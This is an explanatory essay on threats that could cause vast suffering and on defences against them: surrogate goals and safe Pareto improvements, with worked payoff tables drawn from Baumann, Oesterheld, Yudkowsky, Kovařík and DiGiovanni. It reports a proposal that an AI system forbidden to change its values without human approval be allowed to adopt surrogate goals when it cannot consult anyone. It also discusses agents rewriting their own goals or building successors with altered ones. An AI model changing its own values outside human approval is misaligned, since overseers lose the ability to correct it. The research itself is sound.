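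The targets may also weigh suffering too lightly. If they give it a weight of 20 when the right weight is 1,000, the threateners still use 0.05% of space, but the suffering cancels half the value of everything else.

The limit does not apply to threateners that are spiteful, overestimate how often targets give in, or punish defiance to impress others who never learn of the punishment.

### How the verdict depends on the moral view

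Forethought's hopes for a mostly-great future, meaning one with at least half the value of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve, depend largely on trade. Both sides consent to a trade, and both can agree that the contract itself makes the world no worse. In Forethought's example of a threat, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he does not value at all. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

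Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold some good that she could produce with few resources. MacAskill finds these possibilities less worrying, because threatening a specific harm generally gives more leverage for the same resources. But he notes that the law currently offers far fewer remedies against threats to withhold a large good.

Threats could damage the future even if nobody carried one out. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others, so extortion would mostly take resources from them. A civilization that gave up a tenth of its remaining territory to each of ten threateners in turn would keep only 35% of what it started with. The formula above leaves out this loss because it counts every galaxy not used for suffering as flourishing, including the ones Alice now owns. The loss also makes trade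 less useful, since a moral minority with fewer galaxies has less to offer.

Forethought assumes that executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources, then considers their effect under the main kinds of moral view. Some views put a ceiling on the value of the future, so that beyond a certain point more happy lives add nothing, while others let it grow without limit. Views with a ceiling also differ in whether they add up the good and the bad before applying the ceiling or count the two separately.

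| How value behaves | How bad things count | Prospect of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| Has a ceiling; good and bad added together | Not much more than good things | Likely |
| Has a ceiling; good and bad added together | Much more than good things | Unlikely |
| Has a ceiling; good and bad counted separately | Badness has a limit at least as large as the ceiling on goodness | Unlikely; net value is at most zero |
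| Has a ceiling; good and bad counted separately | Badness has no limit, or a much larger one | Unlikely; the future is probably net negative |
| No ceiling | Not much more than good things | Uncertain |
| No ceiling | Much more than good things | Unlikely |

Suppose there are 10 billion galaxies, and executed threats fill 1% of them with suffering while the rest flourish. Suppose also that the value of the future has a ceiling, which a million galaxies of net flourishing are enough to reach. If suffering and flourishing count equally, 9.9 billion galaxies of flourishing minus 100 million of suffering leaves 9.8 billion, far above the ceiling, so the future is as good as it could be. If suffering counts 1,000 times as much as flourishing, it outweighs the flourishing about ten times over.

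If we count happiness and suffering separately, the 9.9 billion happy galaxies are worth no more than a million of them would be. The 100 million galaxies of suffering easily reach any limit of similar size in the other direction, so the total is at best zero. Weighting the two equally doesn't avoid this, and neither does a very small f, because the universe is so large that suffering in 0.01% of it would reach the limit.

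If value has no upper limit and suffering gets no extra weight, the conclusion is uncertain mainly because trade may be limited, rather than because of threats. Groups that each want as many galaxies as possible have little to trade, unless the same resources can satisfy several of them at once. Forethought gives the example of a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which would please people who care only about happiness and those who care mainly about wisdom.

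Most of these views are sensitive to executed threats, and nobody can be confident which view is right, so Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even at considerable sacrifice. It adds that executed threats could make some futures worse than extinction. The conclusion relies on the assumed share, which the essay doesn't try to estimate. It also relies on moral views that weigh suffering heavily or count it separately, because a 1% share does little damage on a classical utilitarian view. Forethought says it has not looked into the problem in any depth.

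### Other possible sources of vast suffering

The suffering from executed threats has to be compared with suffering from causes that need no conflict. The most obvious are Baumann's incidental s-risks, and Anthis adds safaris, war games and a labour force to build distant colonies as possible causes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call beings created for their usefulness "sentient tools", which could include insects spread to other planets to make them habitable. Wildlife could add greatly to the total, since there are already between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human.

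Any suffering in minds used as tools would be a by-product of their work, but a threatener would design its victims to suffer as much as possible. If these victims suffered 1,000 times as much per unit of resources as badly treated workers, threats that used 0.01% of space would cause as much suffering as workers who used 10%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that minds optimized for good or bad feeling, rather than tools, could be the main influence on whether the future is good.

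By-product suffering should also be easier to reduce. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that a little concern for tools would greatly reduce their suffering, since owners could probably avoid most of it and keep most of the output. But when a society starts to care about suffering, threats might become worse, because threateners can use that concern against it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space would be bad in expectation only on views that give fairly strong priority to avoiding bad outcomes. They argue that future agents will probably share our considered values to some extent or be indifferent to them, and will very rarely want exactly what we want to prevent. This argument doesn't cover threats, because a threatener need not want the suffering it threatens to cause. For threats, they rely on an expectation, stated in a footnote, that few resources would be involved.

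Anthis is more pessimistic. He lists threats as one of six arguments for expecting human expansion to do more harm than good, alongside six for expecting the reverse and several that could go either way. He gives two reasons to worry less about threats: targets could commit in advance to resisting, and threats may rarely need to be carried out to work. He scored all the arguments himself and combined the scores in different ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. He urges great caution with these figures, which are subjective and cover all the arguments together, so they don't measure the harm from threats alone.

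According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, reducing the risk of human extinction is good by a person's own values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is higher than the rate at which that person would trade one for the other. The Center recommends that people with suffering-focused views cooperate closely with those trying to prevent extinction, rather than work against them, while trying to make the worst futures less likely.

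Human extinction also wouldn't guarantee a universe without threats. MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that alien civilizations would eventually settle our part of space if all life on Earth died out. If they did, much of the effect of human extinction would be to change which civilizations bargain there.

### Objections from speculation

One objection is that the argument multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous quantity, which can make almost any remote possibility look urgent. The quantity cancels out when we compare threats with the other contents of the same future, since a larger universe would contain more flourishing as well as more suffering, but the probability still matters. If each of the five premises set out at the beginning has an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 3%. With f at 1%, the expected loss is then about 0.3%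 of the future's value for someone with a weight of 10, and about 31% for someone with a weight of 1,000. If each premise has only a 10% chance, even the second figure falls to 0.01%. The argument therefore depends heavily on probabilities that hardly anyone can estimate precisely.

Threats are harder to compare with present-day problems, because the size of the universe does not cancel out of that comparison. Someone who refuses to act on small chances of vast outcomes can reasonably ignore s-risks from threats, but should also ignore small chances of securing a vast and happy future. The Center on Long-Term Risk grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, but argues that extra work on them may be especially valuable because they are neglected.

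In theory, f depends on what targets own and how often they give in, but there is no record of dealings between civilizations from which to estimate either. Critics can fairly say that a figure such as 1% is only an illustration. The case for ignoring threats has the same weakness, however, because the expectation that advanced societies will cooperate is just as hard to check.

A third complaint is that the arguments are too easy to reverse. A civilization that can create suffering to punish A can also create happiness to reward it, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention gains from trade between altruistic and indifferent agents as the positive side of the same situation. But B has more reason to threaten A than to reward it. With one galaxy, B could offer A flourishing worth 1 or threaten it with suffering worth 20. Even at a weight of 1, B would prefer the threat because, as explained earlier,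 it has to use its own resources to keep a promise that works.

The complaint is stronger against attempts to reduce the danger. Better ways of making commitments could support either treaties or extortion, and spreading compassion could reduce by-product suffering while giving threateners more leverage. According to MacAskill, many people who work on s-risks have concluded that they are "clueless" because reliable ways to reduce these risks are hard to find. He suspects that improving good futures is generally the higher priority, partly for this reason and partly because he expects bad things to be less common than missed opportunities for good ones, but he is far from certain.

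### Why researchers publish so little

The numbers would be easier to judge if more people had written about them. MacAskill's list of existing public discussion of threats includes only the preface to Clifton's research agenda and Baumann's essay on surrogate goals. Forethought attributes this scarcity to the fear, described in the first section, that merely learning about threats can make them more likely.

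A paper that explains why threatening to create suffering would work might give the idea to someone who had never thought of it. A detailed account of which threats a group would find hardest to resist would help anyone who wanted to extort that group. In a commitment race, a party that learns how much it could gain by binding itself early might do so before thinking it through. These dangers are greater for threats between people or AI systems on Earth, who could read the research, than for threats from alien civilizations, which would have had plenty of time to work out the same ideas themselves.

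Silence has disadvantages too. Outsiders can't check a claim about the probability of threats if the reasoning behind it is private, and mistakes may go uncorrected for longer when few critics see them. Some defences also have to be public, since a commitment to refuse can't deter a threatener that has never heard of it.

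## Surrogate goals: giving the threatener a harmless target

A refused threat causes suffering only because the threatener carries it out. A surrogate goal is one that the target would not otherwise care about but adopts and defends as firmly as its original goal. The threatener can then threaten that goal instead, and nobody suffers if the target refuses. If this works, it changes only what happens after a refusal.

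Baumann illustrates the idea with Alice, who likes money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob, who might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Before he does, Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay and he makes it, she will be horrified but alive. People can't easily change what they care about, though Baumann wonders whether fury at the burning of a flag or a holy book works a little like a surrogate for the success of a country or a religion. He mainly has AI systems in mind, since their designers could include the extra goal from the start.

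Suppose that A does something similar and comes to dislike a galaxy full of platinum spheres exactly as much as a galaxy full of suffering. Creating either would use up one of B's own galaxies. Suppose also that A gives in to nine in ten threats of either kind. The table counts A's losses by its original values, under which the spheres don't matter.

| Outcome | Chance | Threat of suffering: A | Threat of suffering: B | Threat of spheres: A | Threat of spheres: B |
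|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yields | 90% | −10 | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| A refuses and B follows through | 10% | −20 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | | −11 | +8.9 | −9 | +8.9 |

Without the surrogate goal, A loses 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 on average. With it, A loses 0.9 × 10 = 9. B gains 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 on average in both cases, so it has no reason to object.

A still hands over galaxies nine times in ten, so over 100 threats it gives up 900 of them with or without the spheres, and its average loss falls by less than a fifth. But ten galaxies that would have held suffering hold platinum instead. In MacAskill's example of a future where executed threats take up 1% of resources and suffering counts 100 times as much as flourishing, the best possible value was −0.01. If all those threats had harmless targets, the best possible value would be 0.99.

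The galaxies that A gives up also go to a civilization that doesn't care about suffering and may cause some as a by-product. Compassionate civilizations would still lose ground to extorters. Baumann says this part of the problem needs its own solution, and that surrogate goals can work alongside any other defence.

The idea is still attractive despite this, for two reasons. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, point out that a surrogate goal doesn't harm the threatener, whereas a commitment never to give in does. A surrogate goal also doesn't require the target to guess how likely a threat is. If A tried to buy B off in advance, A would have to work out how much B could have extracted, and would overpay if B had never planned to make a threat.

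### Where the idea came from

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work at the institute. Baumann heard about the idea from Oesterheld in conversation and coined the name in a 2017 post, the first publication on the subject.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, though he raised it mainly to explain why it would fail. He was worried about accidents as well as extortion. An AI system that contains a complete account of human values is only one sign error away from a system that works to violate them. Yudkowsky imagined changing the system's goals so that it regarded a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it as the worst thing in the universe. If a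 cosmic ray then flipped the sign of those goals, the system would fill the universe with pieces of paper, which would be a catastrophe but would not involve suffering. Someone who wanted to extort the system would threaten to print the paper instead of threatening to cause suffering.

### Five conditions

A surrogate goal should make no difference when nobody is making threats. An agent that changes its goals usually gets worse at pursuing its original ones, so Baumann recommends choosing an object so rare that preventing it takes no effort. If A instead came to dislike platinum in general, its machines might spend their time stripping the metal out of asteroids instead of helping someone.

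For a surrogate goal to work, the threatener must also be unable to target it and the original goal at once. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, killing her would violate it too, and she would gain nothing. Unrelated goals reduce this problem, but Bob might still threaten both death and the sphere to maximize his threat, even if Alice cared more about the sphere than about her life. Suppose A minds a galaxy of spheres as much as losing 20 galaxies but doesn't mind any further spheres. If B wants to demand 30 galaxies, spheres alone won't be enough, so it also threatens to create a galaxy of suffering. Baumann's solution is a surrogate that A minds increasingly, without limit, as it gets larger, so that B could raise the stakes by threatening to make more spheres.

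The third condition is credibility, because B's choice depends on what it believes about A.

| | B believes that A minds the spheres | B thinks it is a ruse |
|---|---|---|
| A really minds them | B threatens spheres, and refusals harm nobody | B threatens suffering, and A responds as it always would have |
| A is pretending | B threatens spheres, and A ignores the threat | B threatens suffering |

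Pretending to mind the spheres would be better for A if it fooled B, since A would then lose nothing. This gives B good reason to be suspicious, and a little suspicion is enough to make the pretence fail. Suppose B is 95% sure that A minds the spheres and thinks that otherwise A will ignore them. Threatening spheres then brings B 0.95 × 8.9 − 0.05 × 1, or about 8.4 galaxies on average. Threatening suffering brings it 8.9, so B threatens suffering instead.

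A can compensate B for the risk. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research plan, DiGiovanni suggests that the target respond to a threat against its surrogate as it would to a somewhat more harmful threat against its original goal. If A yields to threats against the spheres 95 times in 100 instead of 90, B expects slightly more than 8.9 from making them. A loses 9.5 on average, still less than 11. But A can't concede more than 11 galaxies per threat without being worse off than before it adopted the goal, so if B is less than about 81% sure (8.9 divided by 11), A can't offer B enough to make the scheme worthwhile for both.

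Once A minds the spheres, it has an incentive to keep quiet about them, because publicity attracts threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* also describes a tension between credibility and the first condition. We learn what others value largely by watching what they do. Someone who often goes out of their way to avoid death obviously cares about survival, but a well-chosen surrogate goal never affects ordinary behaviour, so nobody sees evidence of it. A could use some resources to hunt for spheres to prove that it cares, but this would waste them. It would do better to build AI systems whose goals outsiders can read directly.

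The fourth condition is threatener-neutrality, meaning that the new goal should leave threats exactly as attractive to threateners as before. If it makes threats less attractive, threateners have a reason to punish A for adopting it. They would aim the punishment at A's original goal, since that is what A cares about while deciding whether to adopt the new one. If the new goal makes threats more attractive, A will face more of them. Suppose a civilization yields to only 5% of threats. B would lose 0.45 galaxies on average by threatening it with suffering, so B makes no threat. If making the spheres took almost no resources, B would gain 0.5 galaxies on average by threatening to make them, so the surrogate goal would have attracted an extorter.

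This balance is hard to get right and harder to keep. Bob might prefer the sphere because murder is illegal and making spheres is not. Better mining could make platinum cheap, or industry could use up the supply. Baumann suggests replacing the fixed object with a rule that picks a suitable surrogate for each set of circumstances. The galaxy of spheres is an attempt at this, because B has to use the same resources to make it as it would to create suffering.

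Perfect neutrality also has a flaw. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, a threatener that does equally well either way might still target the original goal. A could commit to yielding slightly less often to threats of suffering, say 89 times in 100. B would then expect 8.79 from threatening suffering and 8.9 from threatening spheres, so it would choose spheres. But if B ignored the arrangement and threatened suffering anyway, perhaps through incompetence, A would refuse more of those threats than before, and A's average loss would rise from 11 to 11.1.

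Finally, the scheme has to work when many agents adopt surrogates at once. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each of them has a different surrogate, a threat against Alice's sphere puts pressure only on her, so Bob may go back to threatening her life. Similarly, a threat to fill one galaxy with suffering would put pressure on ten compassionate civilizations at once, but if each had its own surrogate, B might need ten galaxies to threaten all the surrogates.

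If civilizations with different goals all shared one surrogate, each would be exposed to threats that would otherwise have targeted only its neighbours. Baumann proposes a shared scheme that assigns a surrogate to every possible goal, so that the more two goals differ, the more their surrogates do. He sees no obvious way for agents to coordinate on one, because the choice is arbitrary. Some agents would also be tempted to cheat, for example by choosing an unusual surrogate that few threateners would bother to target.

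### A goal that is active only under threat

A surrogate goal can also stay inactive until someone makes a threat. Alice would then object to platinum spheres only if someone made them because she had refused a demand. This satisfies the first condition, since spheres that appeared for any other reason would not bother her. DiGiovanni goes further and describes a policy that requires no change of values. The target responds to threats against a harmless outcome as it would to equally credible threats against what it cares about.

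Keeping the surrogate goal dormant shifts the difficulty to recognizing threats. If A's systems mistake a threat to make spheres for an irrelevant announcement, they will ignore it, and B will learn that such threats don't work. If they mistake an ordinary business proposal for a threat, A may pay to prevent something B was never going to do.

Baumann also considers a bolder version, in which A commits to treating a galaxy of happy minds as if it were as bad as a galaxy of suffering, but only when B creates it as a punishment. If B carried out its threats, it would then fill galaxies with happy minds. He calls this variant particularly brittle. One reason to agree is that B must believe A will yield nine times in ten to avoid an outcome that, judging by A's whole history, it would love.

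### Private knowledge about costs

A's choice of surrogate depends on how much B would lose by carrying out each threat, and B knows this far better than A does. B's losses include effects on its reputation and the reactions of third parties, which A may be unable to estimate. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) presents a small model of this problem in which the surrogate goal is perfectly credible and B threatens whichever goal it would lose less by harming.

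Suppose A is uncertain how many galaxies' worth of resources B would need to carry out each of the two threats, and both estimates follow a bell curve with a mean of one galaxy and a standard deviation of a quarter of a galaxy. The threat involving the spheres then takes fewer resources in only half of all cases, so half of the threats still involve suffering. A can improve the odds by choosing a surrogate threat that takes fewer resources to carry out, but this strengthens B's bargaining position. Under Nash's rule with the executed threat as the disagreement outcome, B gets half a galaxy more for every galaxy it saves on carrying out the threat.

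The table applies Baumann's formulas to a target that refuses one threat in ten. The last three columns are averages per threat, in galaxies.

| Average saving for B from making spheres instead of suffering | Share of threats that go to the spheres | Harm that A avoids | Extra that A concedes | Net benefit to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 galaxies | 76% | 1.52 | 0.15 | 1.37 |
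| 0.5 galaxies | 92% | 1.84 | 0.26 | 1.58 |

A concedes a little extra even in the first row, because B now has two threats to choose from and picks the easier one. In this example, A benefits from making the sphere threat much easier for B. But if A refused only one threat in a hundred, it would save 0.18 and lose 0.26 in the last row, so it would have to settle for deflecting about half of the threats.

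Baumann concludes that a target can't make its bargaining loss arbitrarily small and also be confident that threats will go to the surrogate. Adopting a surrogate goal might not be worthwhile for some targets, but it is more likely to be if an executed threat would be extremely bad, as in the cases that matter for s-risks.

B may also be unsure how much A minds the spheres. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, shows that this can lead B to threaten the original goal instead, even when B has no particular suspicion that A is pretending. Suppose B knows that A minds the suffering as much as losing 20 galaxies, but thinks the figure for the spheres is equally likely to be 5, 20 or 35. The average is still 20, but A will not give up 10 galaxies to avoid a loss of 5. From B's point of view, a threat of spheres therefore has a one-in-three chance of failing because A minds them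 too little, a risk that a threat of suffering doesn't carry. To make up for B's doubt, A would have to mind the spheres more than the suffering, which would expose it to larger demands.

### Would the agent undo the change?

Yudkowsky thought the trick would undermine itself. After A adopts its surrogate goal, it minds the spheres as much as suffering. By its new values it loses 11 on average again, so it has the same reason to adopt a second surrogate, this time to protect it from threats about spheres. A might also notice that nobody would make a galaxy of spheres if A didn't hate them. The simplest way to prevent spheres would then be to build successors that don't care about them.

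If A kept changing its surrogate goal, threateners couldn't be sure what the current one was. They would go back to threatening to cause suffering, the one thing they know A cares about.

Yudkowsky mentions a possible repair, which is to choose a surrogate event that would sometimes happen without any threats. An agent that wanted to prevent such events would then have a reason to build successors that wanted the same. But it would also spend some effort preventing them when no one was making threats, so this repair gives up part of Baumann's first condition. Yudkowsky prefers to avoid the problem by not giving early AI systems a full account of human values, so that they contain no description of the worst outcomes. That might protect a particular machine, but it would not much help a civilization whose concern about suffering is already public.

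Baumann replies that the agent could fix its new values in place, for example by valuing their preservation as an end in itself. He admits that it's unclear how to implement this, and that the agent could then never change its goals again, even if it later found a good reason to. The dormant version may avoid the problem. Baumann thinks an agent that still follows its original goals has no incentive to remove the trigger.

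He has a better answer for agents that use updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, instead of choosing each action as it comes. If its policy is to yield to threats of spheres nine times in ten, threateners will use spheres and it will lose 9 instead of 11, so it adopts that policy without ever having to care about spheres. It has no reason to add a second surrogate, which would only protect the spheres. It also has no reason to give up the policy later, because it judges the policy as a whole and a policy of ignoring spheres would bring back the threats of suffering.

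This seems to answer Yudkowsky, but B still has to believe that A reasons this way and will continue to. DiGiovanni treats the resolution to follow such a theory as itself a commitment.

### Would the agent bargain harder?

The comparison of 11 with 9 assumes that A yields as often to threats involving spheres as it did to threats of suffering. Vojta Kovařík argued in a 2021 critique that this assumption is often unrealistic. Once refusing a threat does no harm, those who direct the bargaining have a reason to refuse more often.

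In Kovařík's example, merchants send out caravans and bandits rob them. Suppose the two sides agree that bandits will come unarmed and that caravans will treat them as though they were armed. A caravan that meets unarmed bandits gets 4 by giving in and 9 by resisting. Against armed bandits it gets 3 by giving in and −2 by resisting. Once more than half the bandits come unarmed, the merchants do better by telling their caravans always to resist. The bandits still do better unarmed than armed against such caravans, but worse than before the agreement. Bandits who could visibly commit beforehand would therefore refuse the agreement and keep their weapons, which would force the caravans to give in.

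The result would be the same even if merchants didn't plan their resistance, because those with stubborn caravans would prosper while the others went out of business.

In the example, A would lose 0 instead of 9 if it refused every threat of spheres. B would foresee this, expect to lose a galaxy each time, and go back to threatening suffering. In the worst case, each side thinks it is moving first. A commits to refusing everything because it expects spheres, and B commits to threatening suffering because it expects A to cheat. A then loses 20 on average, nearly twice as much as it would without surrogate goals.

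Oesterheld replied that he and the others who developed the idea knew about this requirement, and that it is sometimes easy to meet. If an agent changes its own goals immediately, the new goals will guide all its later decisions, including how hard to bargain. In other cases, a representative only has to behave as it would have otherwise. Oesterheld imagined two people who each send a lawyer to negotiate, under a contract that pays the lawyer according to how well he does in the substitute game. One client might beg his lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer, who loses money if the negotiation fails, would ignore him. Kovařík accepted that this might work, but suspected that people are better than they realize at picking aggressive lawyers.

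Another participant in the discussion argued that a proper surrogate goal includes a promise not to bargain any harder. Kovařík agreed that such a promise would be enough but didn't see how anyone could make it credible, since A would have to prove how it would have acted in a world without surrogate goals. He thought this would be more realistic for a very advanced AI system in sole charge of humanity's affairs.

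DiGiovanni concludes from this dispute that A should adopt its surrogate goal before deciding how firmly to refuse threats. A will then really mind the spheres when it makes that decision, and will have as much to lose as ever. If A instead sets its bargaining policy first, while expecting threats to involve spheres rather than suffering, it will be tempted to choose a tougher one. DiGiovanni leaves open how strictly the order matters and whether the threatener has to check anything beyond the change of goals itself.

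Kovařík's objection looks strongest where many parties compete and their principals keep adjusting or replacing their representatives. It is weaker for a civilization that permanently hands its bargaining to a single system. Kovařík also worried that an agent that fears toy guns as much as real ones might campaign to ban toy guns, or might refuse a good arrangement in the hope that others will offer a better one next time. A goal that is active only under threat would do much to prevent the campaigning, but not the refusal.

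### Surrogate goals between civilizations

If A broadcasts its surrogate goal when it starts to expand, B will hear about the spheres no later than it learns that A exists. The first sign of A that B can see is light from the expansion, and the broadcast travels just as fast. A civilization that adopts the idea a hundred million years later can't count on this, because its neighbours may already have bound themselves to punish refusals with suffering. Even before seeing any other civilization, B might also have bound itself by building a machine that creates suffering whenever anyone refuses its demands. A's announcement would then make a difference only if B had designed the machine to accept substitutes.

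A would find it much harder to prove that it has a surrogate goal than to announce one. An observer 100 million light-years away can learn about A mostly from its behaviour, so Baumann's tension between credibility and non-interference is at its worst here. B could watch A rescue suffering minds for millions of years and never see it do anything about platinum spheres. A could send an AI system with the surrogate goal for B to inspect, but that would prove little if A still made its decisions at home. B might accept the proof if A gave the system full authority over the galaxies near the border, including the power to surrender them, but A would then be trusting a machine that B had examined in detail.

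A would also have to choose a surrogate that suited a partner it knew almost nothing about. Platinum spheres would be a poor choice if B's region had little platinum, or if B had a use for galaxies full of it. A could instead choose waste, such as B burning up a galaxy's resources for nothing, which any civilization would understand and dislike. But waste on this scale might be visible from far away, unlike suffering inside a computer. A could then check more easily that B had carried out the threat, so B might gain more from threatening waste than from threatening suffering, in which case the surrogate would no longer be threatener-neutral.

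The dormant version requires A to recognize an alien's threat. A can't rely on shared customs to distinguish a threat from an offer by B to change its plans for a fee, and it can't ask, because the answer would take 200 million years to arrive. A goal that is always active avoids this problem, because A would mind a galaxy of spheres whatever the reason for it. Such a galaxy would presumably never form naturally, so the goal would rarely interfere with A's other goals.

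Descendants of Earth would have an easier task, because they could agree on a shared scheme of surrogates before their expeditions separated. Baumann thinks strangers would struggle to find one. But rules made at this stage could also prevent them from adopting surrogate goals later. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who guard against misbehaviour by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. A colony ship millions of years from home would be in much the same position when it met its first aliens. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the system has no way to consult anyone.

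Some threateners will ignore the spheres whatever A does, and one reason is spite. In the earlier example, the mildly spiteful B in effect lost only half a galaxy by creating the suffering, because it enjoyed A's loss. Threatening suffering would bring B 8.95 on average, against 8.9 for threatening spheres, which cause A no loss for B to enjoy. A could win B back by choosing a surrogate that used half a galaxy instead of a whole one. This would not work on a sadist, which would want the suffering for its own sake.

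If a threatener can't be persuaded to target the surrogate goal, A is no worse off than it would have been without one, provided that A still responds to threats of suffering as it did before. A might not do so if it came to rely on the surrogate goal. If A stopped hiding what it cared about, or neglected its other defences because it expected every threat to be harmless, the first neighbour to ignore the spheres would find A easier to extort than before.

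## Safe Pareto improvements: the proofs and the experiments

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. The idea applies to games in which the parties with something at stake, called principals, have delegates (people or AI systems) decide for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the delegates play that leaves every principal at least as well off, however the delegates would have played without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defined the idea formally and proved the main theorems about it.

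Suppose the delegates face a game G. Nobody knows what outcome they will reach, so we can treat it as a random variable, Π(G). The principals can replace G with a changed game G′, in which they forbid some moves or tell the delegates to value the outcomes differently. G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

u<sub>i</sub>(Π(G′)) ≥ u<sub>i</sub>(Π(G)) for every principal i, with certainty,

where u<sub>i</sub> measures how good an outcome is by principal i's own values, whatever i has told its delegate to value.

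In an ordinary bargain, each principal compares the proposed deal with what it expects to get otherwise, so it needs an estimate of how the delegates would play. Principals often have no such estimate, and may have appointed delegates because they couldn't work out the game themselves. A safe Pareto improvement requires no such estimate, because every outcome the delegates might have reached has a counterpart in the new game that is no worse for anyone.

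### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have just found oil. Each appoints a delegate, who decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
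|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army can invade one without, so each delegate will raise an army whatever it expects the other to do. This leaves only the four cells in the upper left. If both delegates demand the desert, there is a war.

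The two governments can instead sign a contract under which neither raises an army. Each also tells its delegate to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The delegates then face this game:

| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, no army | −3, −3 (really 1, 1) | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same numbers as before, so they should demand and refrain exactly when they would have done so with armies. But if both demand, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. The other three outcomes are worth the same as before.

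Suppose each government thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will back down and a 10% chance of war. Each expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 from the original game. No compromise can satisfy both, because they would need 3 between them and no outcome is worth more than 2 in total. But each expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 under the contract, so both will sign, even though at least one of them is badly mistaken about the other.

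Civilizations A and B could make a similar contract. B would threaten to make platinum spheres instead of threatening to cause suffering, and A's delegate would treat the spheres as though they were as bad as suffering. As with a surrogate goal, refusing B's demands would no longer harm A, and B would do exactly as well as before. B might not sign, since it would gain nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe unilateral improvements, in which only one principal changes its delegate's instructions. In their example, two people's robots share a resource. One robot has an incentive to steal from it, so the other restricts access, which slows both robots down. If the first robot's owner forbids theft and adjusts the robot's goals so that it still chooses between projects as it would have before, the other robot does best to allow free access, and both owners gain.

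A surrogate goal that A adopts without B's agreement is also a unilateral change, but the proof doesn't quite cover it. In the robot example, the second robot strictly prefers to relax its controls, whereas B gets the same from threatening spheres as from threatening suffering, so the theory doesn't predict which it will choose. To make B prefer threatening spheres, A would have to yield slightly less often to threats of suffering, as the last section described.

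### What the delegates must do

The argument for the Demand Game makes two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose a move that does worse than some other move whatever the other side does, and removing such moves from the game doesn't change how they play the rest. Second, they play isomorphic games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the moves of one gives the payoffs of the other, apart from a change of scale or a constant added to a player's payoffs.

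To show that delegates could satisfy both assumptions, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each owns a book with one page for every possible game structure. A delegate crosses out the moves that no sensible player would make, finds the page that matches what is left, and follows the recommendation there. The delegate would treat the armed and unarmed games alike, because they have the same structure once those moves are crossed out.

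Without this consistency, the guarantee fails. Suppose Aliceland's delegate would have let Bobbesia have the desert because it feared a war, giving Aliceland 0 and Bobbesia 2. If knowing that no war can happen makes the delegate bolder, it will demand the desert too, and each country will get 1. Bobbesia is then worse off than without the contract, and if it foresees this, it will keep its army. Kovařík's merchants broke the same assumption when they told their caravans to resist once the bandits came unarmed.

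Labels can also affect how people play. Schelling found that people often coordinate on an option that stands out, such as a river on a map, even if the payoffs give them no reason to prefer it. So two games with the same payoffs but different labels might have different outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should be part of the description of the game. This keeps the theorem valid but makes it harder to apply to A, because a threat to make platinum spheres has a very different context from a threat to create suffering.

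The assumption about bad moves can also fail if the delegates can make further commitments or meet repeatedly. For example, a delegate might go unarmed today to build trust for later. The moves in the game would therefore have to cover any commitments that A's and B's delegates could make, including B's commitment to carry out its threat.

### The main theorems

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a change is a safe Pareto improvement exactly when each outcome of the old game can be matched with outcomes of the new one that are at least as good for every principal. Finding a safe improvement therefore requires finding such a match and good reason to believe the delegates will follow it.

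They also prove that self-interested principals could stick to any safe improvement. Each would tell its delegate to play the new game if the other side had given a matching instruction, and otherwise to play as harshly as possible, which in the Demand Game means raising an army and demanding the desert. Neither principal would then gain by giving a different instruction. The result requires each principal to do at least as well in the original game as it could against an opponent bent on harming it.

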